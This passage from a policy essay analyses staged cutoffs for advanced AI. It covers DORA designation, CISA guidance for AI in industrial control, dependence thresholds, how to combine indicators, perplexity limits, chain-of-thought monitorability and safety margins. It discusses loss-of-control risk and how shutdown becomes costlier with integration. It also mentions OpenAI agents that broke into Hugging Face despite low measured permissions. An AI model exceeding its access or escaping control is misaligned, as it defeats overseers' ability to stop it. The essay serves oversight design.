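Finance provides the closest working precedent for a threshold on these quantities. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets three EU financial supervisors jointly designate technology companies as critical to the sector and oversee them directly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out how they choose which companies to designate.

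In the first step, a provider must pass every one of these numerical tests:

| Test | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| Reach | At least 10% of the firms in one category, such as insurers, use the provider for critical or important functions, and those firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets |
| Systemically important banks | The provider serves one bank of global importance, or three other systemically important banks, or one of those others with an importance score above 3,000 |
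| Other systemic institutions | It serves one systemic exchange, clearing house, securities depository or trade repository, or three systemic institutions of other kinds |
| Substitutability | For at least 10% of the firms in one category, no other provider has the capacity to take over, or switching would be highly difficult |

A company that supported critical functions at 12% of insurers would pass the reach test if those insurers held 25% of the industry's assets, but not if they held 8%. Using the company's services to draft emails doesn't count.

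In the second step, supervisors use their judgement to assess how severely firms would suffer if the service stopped, how vital the service is to them, and whether real alternatives exist. They also consider how much the systemic institutions depend on each other and whether the provider relies on the same subcontractors as other providers.

The information comes from registers in which financial firms must record their technology contracts. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator and one of the three supervisors, describes the first round. The supervisors collected the registers, assessed the providers, notified those they considered critical and let them respond. On 18 November 2025, they published the final list of 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM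 and Bloomberg (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*).

The procedure covers, at least roughly, four of the five quantities. The reach test combines presence with concentration, the question about stopping the service concerns dependence, and the links between institutions are a form of coupling. The procedure leaves out authority, so a model that advises on a critical function counts the same as one that carries it out.

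For AI, the 10% cut-off also leaves a possible gap. Suppose 20 software companies each serve 5% of insurers and all use the same model. None of them passes the reach test, so supervisors never check whether they share a subcontractor. The regulation's preamble says supervisors should also assess subcontractors in their own right. That would cover the model's developer, but only if the registers or other data reveal who it is.

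Supervisors may also rely on outdated data, since the figures can stop at the end of the year before the assessment. If a model's share of a category rises from 6% to 12% during the year of the assessment, supervisors could still treat it as below the threshold.

No company that specialises in AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was on the list as of 2 December 2026, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no date. An official at Ireland's central bank expected one to join the list "sooner rather than later".

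Designation under DORA leads to closer review, the mildest stage of a staged cutoff, but doesn't limit how many banks may use a provider. National authorities also have a power closer to a cutoff. As a last resort, they can make financial firms suspend their use of a designated provider's service until the provider has dealt with the risks identified. They must first consider whether a suspension would endanger the firms' own operations, a concern that will carry more weight for more critical providers.

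### AI in industrial control systems

DORA covers money and data, but an AI that runs a pump or a circuit breaker can also cause physical damage. Engineers call the computers that monitor and control such equipment operational technology. The CISA guidance, published in December 2025 by agencies from seven countries, sorts AI in operational technology by how close it is to the machinery.

Sensors and valves are at the lowest level and mainly supply data. Above them, some local controllers run small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Supervisory systems use AI to spot early signs of faults, predict when maintenance will be needed and advise operators. Business networks are at the top. Large language models are typically used there, sometimes with data exported from the control systems, while the lower levels mostly use narrower predictive models.

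This placement is reassuring because the systems closest to frontier models are furthest from the machinery. But CISA expects suppliers to offer more devices with AI that can modify controls. It tells operators to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can grow before anyone notices them. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

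CISA also asks operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example if an AI's performance falls too low. These cutoffs apply within a single plant. If the AI fails, conventional automation or manual operation should still be available, and the operator's emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The guidance is voluntary and gives no numerical levels.

The guidance includes a fictional example in which a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better overall equipment effectiveness, but no target for how quickly its staff could carry on without the AI. This omission matters little for a system that only gives advice, but an operator who followed the example for a system that controls equipment would never measure its dependence on the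 AI.

The EU's AI Act has binding rules for some of these systems. It classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. One example in the Act's preamble is a system that monitors water pressure. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. For the infrastructure systems described here, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

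According to the Act's preamble, a safety component protects people, property or the infrastructure itself but isn't necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI that schedules power stations to save fuel might therefore not count as a safety component, even if the grid operator could no longer do the scheduling without it. The Act mainly addresses the damage a faulty system could do, and it has no threshold for how much service would be lost without the system.

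### Missing data

The most frequent statistics on AI use come from general business surveys. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI to produce goods or services and whether they expect to within six months. The survey is inexpensive and timely, but it doesn't distinguish an electricity company that uses a chatbot to answer billing questions from one that lets AI control substations. The Financial Stability Board notes that large numbers of small firms can also hide what the biggest institutions are doing. This matters for infrastructure, where a few large operators may serve most of the population.

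Even in finance, regulators know much more about presence than about the other quantities. The board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none more often. The board found little evidence that anyone was assessing in depth how easily firms could replace their AI services. The few authorities that tried to judge which services were critical generally relied on the firms' own ratings.

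British surveys show one way to measure dependence on AI. Outside companies implemented 33% of AI uses in UK financial services in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. Over the same period, the top three model providers' share of mentions by firms rose from 18% to 44%. Firms rated only about 16% of the outside implementations as highly material. These figures are now two years old, and the number of mentions is weak evidence of how much work each model does.

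The board proposes better indicators, including:

- the number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected providers;
- the cost of switching to another provider and the time it would take;
- the number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations use outside AI services, and their share of the sector's assets.

Most of these indicators would work equally well for electricity or water if they counted customers served instead of assets. The information is hard to get, though. Banks already have to keep registers of their technology contracts, but no comparable public data seem to exist for AI in power grids, waterworks or hospitals. Developers can't supply this information by themselves, because they often can't see who ends up relying on their models. A full register might also help an attacker choose targets, so regulators would probably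 have to keep it confidential and publish only totals.

### A cutoff that nobody dares use

Integration raises the harm that a failing or hostile system can do. It also raises the cost of switching the system off. If p is the probability that leaving the system running leads to disaster, L is the loss in that case and C is the cost of switching it off, then switching off is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

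Suppose an AI system could do £100 billion of damage and switching it off would cost £100 million. A 0.1% probability of that damage is enough to justify switching it off. Some years later, hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the system. It could now do £200 billion of damage, but switching it off would cost £20 billion, so the probability has to be 10%, which is 100 times as high even though the potential damage has only doubled.

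This result depends on C growing faster than L. If the only danger is that the AI fails in the infrastructure it runs, C and L may grow together, and the required probability may hardly change. But if the danger is that the system escapes human control, L is already enormous before any infrastructure depends on the system, and integration mostly adds to C. Integration may also raise p, since every connection gives a hostile system another way to act. A higher p would strengthen the case for switching off, but the people deciding would have to notice the increase and agree on it.

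Officials would also be under pressure to wait. The harm from a shutdown is immediate and obvious, and the public knows whom to blame, but nobody sees a disaster that the shutdown prevents. False alarms also do more harm as dependence grows, and after one unnecessary blackout an official would be reluctant to risk another.

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to draw AI into more of these settings. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire on their own, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a system pursuing the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction. People would then have to indefinitely prevent any such trigger from leading to disaster. Stix and colleagues recommend emergency plans that are easy to put into action, but integration makes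 a shutdown harder in these circumstances.

This is a good reason to set an early threshold on dependence itself. A simple version would require operators to be able to return to manual operation in less time than their customers can manage without the service. If a town's water towers hold 12 hours' supply, the water company would have to show that it could switch to running the pumps by hand well within 12 hours. A company that failed couldn't give its AI any more control until it passed. This restriction would cause little disruption because nobody would have to switch anything off.

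### Fallback and substitutes

Infrastructure can integrate more AI without becoming more dependent on it. An operator can let AI run its pumps every day and still keep staff who can take over, or a contract with a second supplier. C would then stay low, and a late cutoff would remain usable. Similarly, airlines still train pilots to land by hand even though airliners fly mostly on autopilot.

The EU's rules for finance encourage such preparation. Financial firms' contracts with technology providers must cover business continuity, moving data elsewhere and ending the service, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. In July 2026, the EU supervisors explained how they expect firms to manage the technology risks from frontier AI under these rules, but placed no new duties on its developers.

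Substitutes work best when a problem affects only one supplier. Even then, in the electricity example, losing the largest supplier would force the other two to double their combined output, from half the market to all of it. A second supplier doesn't help if it uses the same model as the first. A different model may not be available either. If a regulator withdrew one model for crossing a capability threshold, its closest competitors might soon cross it too, because leading developers often reach similar capabilities within months of each other. An older, weaker model or the conventional automation that CISA recommends would be a safer substitute, provided the operator has kept it in working order.

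Manual fallback avoids this problem but depends on skills that people lose without practice. CISA lists this skill loss among the risks of AI in industrial settings and suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses.

No infrastructure operator seems to have published a test in which it withdrew an AI system and timed the return to manual operation. Reuters reported two outages in the autumn of 2026 that served as unplanned tests of a similar kind, one lasting several hours at Google Cloud and the other 24 hours at Microsoft. Supervisors could ask the affected firms how long they took to switch to their fallback and what they lost during the switch.

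One older incident gives some encouragement. In December 2015, hackers took over control systems on Ukraine's grid and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. The power companies restored service within about six hours by sending crews to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. But the grid had not come to rely on AI, so the incident provides little evidence of how operators would manage after years of leaving decisions to it.

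The best evidence on whether relying on AI erodes people's skills comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients might explain part of the fall. It covered only a few months before and after the change, which suggests that skills can fade quickly.

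A successful test at one operator doesn't prove that all operators could return to manual control at the same time. Suppose 20 water companies each need a specialist crew for four hours to switch their pumps to manual control, and the region has five crews. Any company testing alone would finish in four hours, well within the 12 hours of water in its towers. If all 20 lost the same AI model at once, the crews would need four rounds, and the last five companies would wait 16 hours, four hours longer than their water would last.

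## Combining indicators into stages

Self-improvement, external actuation and dependence are measured in different units, and one can rise without the others. A system might do most of a laboratory's research with no outside connection, or run half a country's power stations without being able to improve itself. A staged cutoff needs a rule for combining these measurements into a single stage, and two reasonable rules can put the same system at opposite ends of the scale.

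### Three systems under four rules

Suppose testers score each indicator from 0 to 10. A combined score below 5 is green, 5 or more is yellow, 7 or more is orange, and 9 or more is red. Here are three invented systems:

| System | Self-improvement | External actuation | Infrastructure dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research model in an isolated laboratory | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Narrow program that controls power stations | 1 | 6 | 8 |
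| General assistant used in many offices | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first rule, a weighted sum, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If each weight is one third, the result is the ordinary average. The second rule takes the highest of the three scores, and the third multiplies them together. Taking the cube root of the product returns it to a scale of 0 to 10.

The fourth rule, a logical gate, uses conditions instead of a formula. In this example the conditions are:

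- yellow if any indicator reaches 5;
- orange if self-improvement reaches 8, or if self-improvement and actuation both reach 5;
- red if self-improvement reaches 8 and actuation reaches 5.

| Rule | Research model | Grid controller | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.3, green | 5.0, yellow | 6.0, yellow |
| Highest score | 9, red | 8, orange | 6, yellow |
| Cube root of product | 0, green | 3.6, green | 6.0, yellow |
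| Gate | Orange | Yellow | Orange |

The average and the highest score rank the three systems in opposite orders. In the average, the research model's low scores on two indicators offset its extreme score for self-improvement. Even if it scored 10 for self-improvement, its average would be only 3.7. Weighting self-improvement at 60% and the other two indicators at 20% each raises the research model to 5.6, which makes it yellow, but lowers the grid controller to 3.4, which makes it green.

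Multiplying the scores makes some sense, since a model that truly couldn't affect anything outside its laboratory couldn't harm anyone outside it. But when testers measure zero, the true value is rarely zero. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would have scored very low on actuation if the score had been based on an inventory of their permissions. Errors in small scores also have a large effect, since scoring actuation at 1 when it should be 2 halves the product.

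Taking the highest score avoids both problems, but it gives a system that scores 8 on everything the same rating as one that scores 8 on a single indicator. It also produces more false alarms as designers add indicators. If each indicator wrongly reads high 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with three indicators and 40% with ten.

Gates can specify which combinations of indicators are dangerous, but someone has to think of each combination beforehand. In the example, self-improvement combined with outside reach is the worst case, and the grid controller stays at yellow because a narrow program is unlikely to escape control. The danger with the controller is that it fails, so the remedy is a working fallback. Joining two tests with "and" also makes a gate miss more dangerous systems. If each test independently misses 20% of dangerous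 systems, requiring both to detect a system misses 36%, while requiring only one misses 4%.

For catastrophic risk, a gate with a backstop is probably the best of these options. The gate would cover known combinations of indicators, and the backstop would trigger a restriction if any one indicator scored very high. An average is easier to defend when the action is also a matter of degree, such as the size of a fee or the frequency of inspections.

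### The Pre-Critical Recursive Cutoff

The levels of 5, 7 and 9 come from *Pre-Critical Recursive Cutoff*, which an independent researcher published on 1 March 2026 and later revised. The paper's boundary is meant to take effect while people can still intervene, before modification cycles, external actuation and infrastructural integration together make a system's course irreversible.

The proposal has not had peer review. The author posted it to Zenodo, a repository that doesn't review uploads, and asked for feedback on the forum LessWrong. LessWrong automatically rejected that post under its rule against text written or edited with a language model. The proposal therefore seems to have had little outside criticism.

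The levels are yellow at 5, orange at 7 and red at 9. The author's website, LUMINA-30, explains that they indicate when an operator should consider review, throttling, isolation or cutoff. The author says they are "not empirically fixed constants" and that systems don't all become unsafe at the same values. A score of 7 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular probability of harm.

This calibration note describes the score as bounded but doesn't give a formula for it, and the meaning of the levels depends heavily on the formula. Suppose again that each of the three indicators runs from 0 to 10:

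| If the score is | A system is red when |
|---|---|
| The plain total, out of 30 | The scores add up to 9, for example 3, 3 and 3 |
| The average | The scores add up to 27, so none can be below 7 |
| The highest score | Any one indicator reaches 9 |
| The cube root of the product | The product reaches 729, so none can be below about 7.3 |

The plain total would stop fairly ordinary systems, while the average is too lenient. A system that had fully automated AI research and could break into any network would score 10 on both, but if it scored 6 on infrastructure dependence, its average would be 8.7 and it would stay at orange. This is close to the case the proposal is meant to prevent. Of the four methods, only the highest score gives a sensible red level, but it ignores combinations, which the paper treats as the source of the danger.

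The note also proposes lowering the levels when a system runs faster, gains tools or privileges, or spreads across more machines, and when people become slower to approve a stop. But new tools already raise the actuation score, so they count twice. This makes the rule more cautious, which may be intentional. The note doesn't specify how far to lower the levels, so two reviewers could follow it faithfully and put the same system in different stages.

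Adding or averaging scores makes sense only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of something. LUMINA-30's *Boundary Check Scoring Guide*, for example, helps reviewers record whether people could still refuse an AI system's action before it did irreversible harm. A score of 1 means that they couldn't, 2 means that nobody can verify whether they could, and 3 means that they could refuse in theory but not in practice. The guide offers these scores for comparing cases. Averaging a case scored 1 with a case scored 3 would give 2, or "not verifiable", which is true of neither.

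The proposal is more useful as a set of questions than as a score. It has reviewers consider capability, connections and privileges together with the time people need to stop the system. Most company frameworks don't combine these. LUMINA-30's *LUMINA 30 and PCRC Relationship* describes the cutoff as one possible mechanism that doesn't replace incident review.

### How other regimes combine measurements

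Bank supervisors have used a weighted sum for years. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, scores the largest banks to decide how much extra capital they must hold. Five categories each count for 20% of the score: size, links with other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. A bank's score in each category reflects its share of the total for a worldwide sample of large banks, with 100 points for each percentage point.

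The Committee caps the score for hard-to-replace services at 500 points because it found that a few banks' dominance in payments and custody affected their scores more than the Committee intended. Suppose a bank scores 1,200 in this category and 500, 500, 400 and 400 in the other four. Its average is 600 without the cap and 460 with it. Scores from 130 upwards fall into buckets 100 points wide, so the cap moves the bank from the fifth bucket to the fourth and lowers its extra capital requirement from 3.5% to 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets.

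The cap is designed to limit the effect of an extreme score. That is tolerable when only one percentage point of capital is at stake, but a staged cutoff for AI needs a rule that low scores cannot cancel an extreme one. The Basel scores are also relative, so if every large bank doubled in size and complexity, no score would change. Frontier developers tend to advance together, so a relative score could stay flat while all their systems became more dangerous.

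Other frameworks rate each area of risk separately instead of adding up scores. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, published a risk framework in 2025 that divides each area into three zones. In the green zone, developers can deploy a model and monitor it as usual. Past a "yellow line" they need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and past a "red line" they must suspend development or deployment. When the laboratory tested models from mid-2025, it placed most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion but none there for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, a difference that a single overall rating would have hidden.

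Western companies also set levels separately for each domain. OpenAI's original 2023 framework did include an overall rating, but this was just the highest rating in any category. GPT-4o was rated "medium" overall in 2024 because it was medium for persuasion and low for everything else. The 2025 version instead ties safeguards to the domain in which a model reaches a level, so nobody has to weigh hacking ability against knowledge of biology.

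Judging each ability against its own threshold works well for dangers that arise separately. But a model just below "high" for both cyberattacks and self-improvement triggers nothing, even though each ability could make the other more dangerous. Google DeepMind's framework comes closer to requiring two indicators together in one case. Its first level for a model that might undermine human control covers situational awareness together with stealth, since a model would need both.

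Laws tend to use a single indicator, the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

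A common approximation for the number of operations is

6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

Tokens are the words or pieces of words in which a model processes text. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European limit and below the Californian one. Developers can calculate this before training starts, when there is no trained model to test. But the number of operations doesn't directly measure what a model can do. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as one of the estimates above suggests, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about a ninth as many, well below the European limit. The EU partly allows for this by letting the European Commission designate models below the limit as posing systemic risk.

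### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a measure that does reflect gains in efficiency. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki called for an industry standard that would set a first limit on development, state what developers must achieve before passing it, and later add a series of further limits. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in a joint post, Anews reports. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out the principles that limits on how much smarter superintelligence becomes than people should change as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve, and that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

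In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". But Altman and Brockman now write that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

The proposed measure is perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Before each token of a text, a model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has N tokens, then

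log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p over all N tokens)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, which average 0.80. Perplexity is therefore about 2.2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. If a better model raises the second probability from 0.25 to 0.4, log-perplexity falls to 0.69.

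These values are close to the ones at issue. OpenAI says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.7, according to The Free Press Journal. He doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. The best argument for a general measure is that a limit on perplexity could stop a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test, whereas a hacking test can detect only hacking. Developers also track prediction error during training, so they could stop a run at the limit instead of finding out afterwards that they had passed it.

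Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* lists:

- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out gains made after pretraining, such as those from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before answering.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of any text is unpredictable.

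Scoring models per byte of text instead of per token would partly solve the first problem. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose the values of −ln p for a passage add up to 800. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80, but an equally good model that splits it into 1,200 scores 0.67 and appears to have passed the 0.68 to 0.7 window. Dividing by the passage's length in bytes gives both models the same score. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested doing this, thezvi reports. OpenAI staff told Davidmanheim in reply that the adjustment was easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. Developers would still have to agree on the test texts.

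The third and more serious weakness is that a limit on perplexity alone could have allowed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pachocki and OpenAI both want other measurements as well, but they don't say how to combine them. An average would be a poor choice, since a flat perplexity score would offset rising scores on capability tests. The limit should apply as soon as either perplexity or a capability test score crosses its threshold.

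The spacing of the stages depends on the lowest possible score, which is unknown. If this floor were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and so would going from 0.70 to 0.65. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so successive limits should get closer together. To set these limits, developers would need to estimate the floor, and they could revise the estimate after each new generation of models.

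Developers might also game the score. In a reply to Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says it would be easy to make perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities that matter. For instance, a developer might train less on the kind of text in the test. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, though he agrees that someone could easily sabotage it on a known set of texts. A secret test set would help, but then developers couldn't measure their own progress towards the limit.

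The evidence linking specific scores to abilities is also thin. It comes mostly from one company's models, after the fact, and thezvi notes that OpenAI admits its set of unseen test text was small. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. Infocom reports that the later post leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, although it appeared within hours of legislative proposals from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

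Thezvi suggests that comparisons between companies can wait, because how scores change within one company's family of models matters more at first. An early limit could therefore be set separately for each developer at, say, 0.05 below its own best score on an agreed date. This would not require a common test, but it would favour whoever was already ahead.

### Monitorability as the first requirement

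OpenAI wants the requirements for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

Developers need to measure this before they can use it as a condition. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test. In the first, testers change a model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and check whether its reasoning reveals the effect. The second concerns how the model reached its answer. The third checks whether a monitor can recognise a given property of the result, such as a deliberate flaw in code.

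A product is the right rule here because either kind of failure makes a monitor useless. A monitor that catches 95% of misbehaviour and correctly clears 90% of harmless runs scores 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. A monitor that raises an alarm on every run catches all the misbehaviour but clears no harmless runs, so its product is 0, whereas an average would give it 50%. A zero is a fault when it comes from an incomplete inventory, but here it correctly describes a monitor that can't tell good behaviour from bad.

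Monitorability is a sensible first requirement, since most other safeguards depend on someone noticing that a model has misbehaved. But it can't be the only requirement for long, because a company might see exactly what a model is doing and still be unable to stop it, or might carry on for commercial reasons.

### Moving between stages

A restriction should end at a lower score than the one that triggers it, so that small changes in the score don't repeatedly switch it on and off. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it for the same reason.

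Suppose a system's true score is 7, testers measure it every month, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5. If orange begins and ends at 7, each reading is as likely to be above 7 as below it, so the restriction would start or stop about six times a year even if the system didn't change. If the restriction ends only when a reading falls below 6, the chance of lifting it by mistake is about 2% a month. Requiring two readings below 6 in a row reduces this chance to about 1 in 2,000, provided the errors are independent.

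The gap can delay the lifting of a restriction. If a system's true score has fallen to 6.5, it is below the level that triggers the restriction, but it would still take about six months on average to get a single reading below 6. This delay is usually worth accepting for catastrophic risks, where lifting a restriction too early can do far more harm than lifting it too late. For an AI that helps to run hospitals, the two harms may be closer in size.

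A lower exit level doesn't help if the restriction itself lowers the score. Suppose an operator cuts off a model's internet access because its actuation score has reached 7. The score drops to 3, so the operator restores access, and the score returns to 7. Testers should instead estimate what the score would be without the restriction. Capability, by contrast, rarely falls. A trained model's perplexity doesn't change, and withdrawing the model doesn't erase what its developer learned by building it. Lifting a capability restriction therefore has to depend on better safeguards, as OpenAI proposes, rather than on a lower score.

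The Pre-Critical Recursive Cutoff tightens its levels whenever a listed change makes a system faster, better connected or harder to stop, but lets operators relax them only after repeated drills show that people can still detect a problem and stop the system in time. Under the Basel rules, by contrast, a bank that moves to a higher bucket has a year to raise the extra capital, while one that moves to a lower bucket gets relief immediately unless its supervisor delays it. Banks need time because they can raise capital only gradually, but waiting a year to apply an AI cutoff would defeat its purpose.

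Fixed measurement dates also make it possible to lower a reading temporarily. Some large banks reduce their activity towards the end of the year, when supervisors take the figures for the score, and increase it afterwards. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. An AI developer could similarly remove an agent's permissions before an inspection and restore them the next day. For a cutoff, the highest reading since the last inspection would be safer than an average, because an agent may need only a few hours of access to do serious damage.

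Rules for moving up should also let a system skip stages. One training run might take a developer past two perplexity limits, and a rule that required a review at yellow before any restriction at orange would then delay the restriction when there was least time to act.

Stein-Perlman raises a harder problem about leaving a stage. He argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. He also points out that a limit on the models a company trains doesn't stop the company from improving its algorithms, so it could make a large jump as soon as the limit was lifted. He would rather cap computing power or require delays before deployment. If he is right about the evidence, a first limit that depends on proof of safety will either last for many years or end under commercial pressure without that proof. Agreeing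 on a specific test of monitorability before anyone reaches the limit would make it less likely that the limit ends without proof, because developers would find it harder to choose a test their models already pass.

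## How early a cutoff must trip

A threshold set at the level believed to be dangerous trips too late. A system may pass that level weeks before the next test, the test may understate its ability, and people need time to act on the result. The threshold therefore has to be below the danger level by a safety margin.

### The margin formula

Suppose an indicator doubles every d months and testers measure it every Δ months. The restriction takes effect L months after a test trips the threshold. Tests may also underestimate the system, so the true value may be up to u times the reading.

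The worst case starts with a reading just below the threshold, T. Nobody acts, although the true value may already be close to uT. The next test comes Δ months later and trips the threshold, and the restriction takes effect L months after that. By then the true value has grown to

u × T × 2^((Δ+L)/d)

The cutoff works only if this is no higher than the danger level, D, so

T ≤ D / (u × 2^((Δ+L)/d))

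To apply this to METR's time horizon, assume that D is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. No experiment supports that number, and it serves only as an example. Assume also that horizons double every four months, that testers measure them every three months and that a restriction takes one month. The horizon then doubles once before the restriction takes effect. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol offers a rough value for u. Under METR's standard scoring, the top of the confidence interval (40 hours) was about 3.5 times the central estimate (11.3 hours). The result is

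T ≤ 160 / (3.5 × 2) ≈ 23 hours

The cutoff has to trip at about a seventh of the danger level. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Highest safe threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 23 hours |
| Horizons double every 89 days, METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 | 18 hours |
| Horizons double every two months | 11 hours |
| Tests take place every month | 32 hours |
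| The restriction takes effect within a day | 27 hours |
| The true value is at most twice the reading | 40 hours |

In this example, more accurate tests would raise the limit more than faster action would. The value of d should be the doubling time expected over the next four months. If AI is speeding up AI research, the past trend gives a doubling time that is too long and a threshold that is too high.

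Both 23 and 18 hours exceed the 16 hours that METR's current tasks can measure reliably. Since the formula gives an upper limit, a designer could set the threshold at 16 hours, but that cutoff would already have tripped, because an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level by the spring of 2026. Testers would need longer tasks before a designer could use a threshold between 16 and 23 hours.

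With the same margin, the proposed two-month limit on OpenAI's models would also have to apply earlier. Using that proposal's doubling time of three and a half months and leaving the other values unchanged, a danger level of 340 hours requires a threshold of about 44 hours. On that trend, horizons would reach 44 hours around September 2026, about ten months before they reached 340 hours.

Some indicators rise by a steady amount instead of doubling, and then the margin is a subtraction. Suppose a regulator considers it dangerous for one AI model to control the supply of more than 50% of a country's electricity customers. The share is rising by 1.5 points a month, the regulator's register may miss 5 points, companies update the register once a year, and moving customers to another system takes six months. The threshold is then

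50 − 5 − 1.5 × (12 + 6) = 18%

A regulator who waited for 40% would act far too late, even though 40% looks like a cautious figure.

### Jumps and unknown danger levels

The formula relies on smooth growth, but a new model can be several doublings ahead of the last one. On AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Testing the older model more often would have given no warning on that measure.

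An ability can also appear suddenly even when the skills behind it improve gradually. If an attack requires ten independent steps and a model's success rate at each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate for the whole attack rises from 11% to 60%.

A designer can allow for jumps by replacing the growth factor with the largest jump that seems plausible. If a new model might have five times the horizon of the last one, the limit in the example falls from 23 hours to about 9. Nobody knows the largest possible jump in advance, so it also helps to tie the timing of tests to the things that cause jumps. Anthropic's original 2023 policy required a test every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. It also set a sixfold buffer between the level that triggered action and the dangerous level. Tests during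 training would catch many jumps, but not those that come afterwards, when someone gives a finished model better tools or lets hundreds of copies work together.

The formula helps even less if the danger level is unknown, because any error in D carries over to T. Suppose experts see a one in ten chance that the true danger level is 40 hours or less. A designer who wants to be 90% sure of acting in time has to use 40 hours, which gives a threshold of about 6 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly twice that, so the designer would have to restrict a model already on the market or accept a larger risk of acting too late. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the danger level is higher, because the danger also depends on how much access people have given these models.

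Some dangers don't register on the chosen scale at all. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. No value of u would have corrected for this, because u multiplies a reading and the tests had produced no reading of the problem. A period of limited use is therefore a useful stage in its own right, provided that the first failures are small enough to survive.

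### Response time and stop-drills

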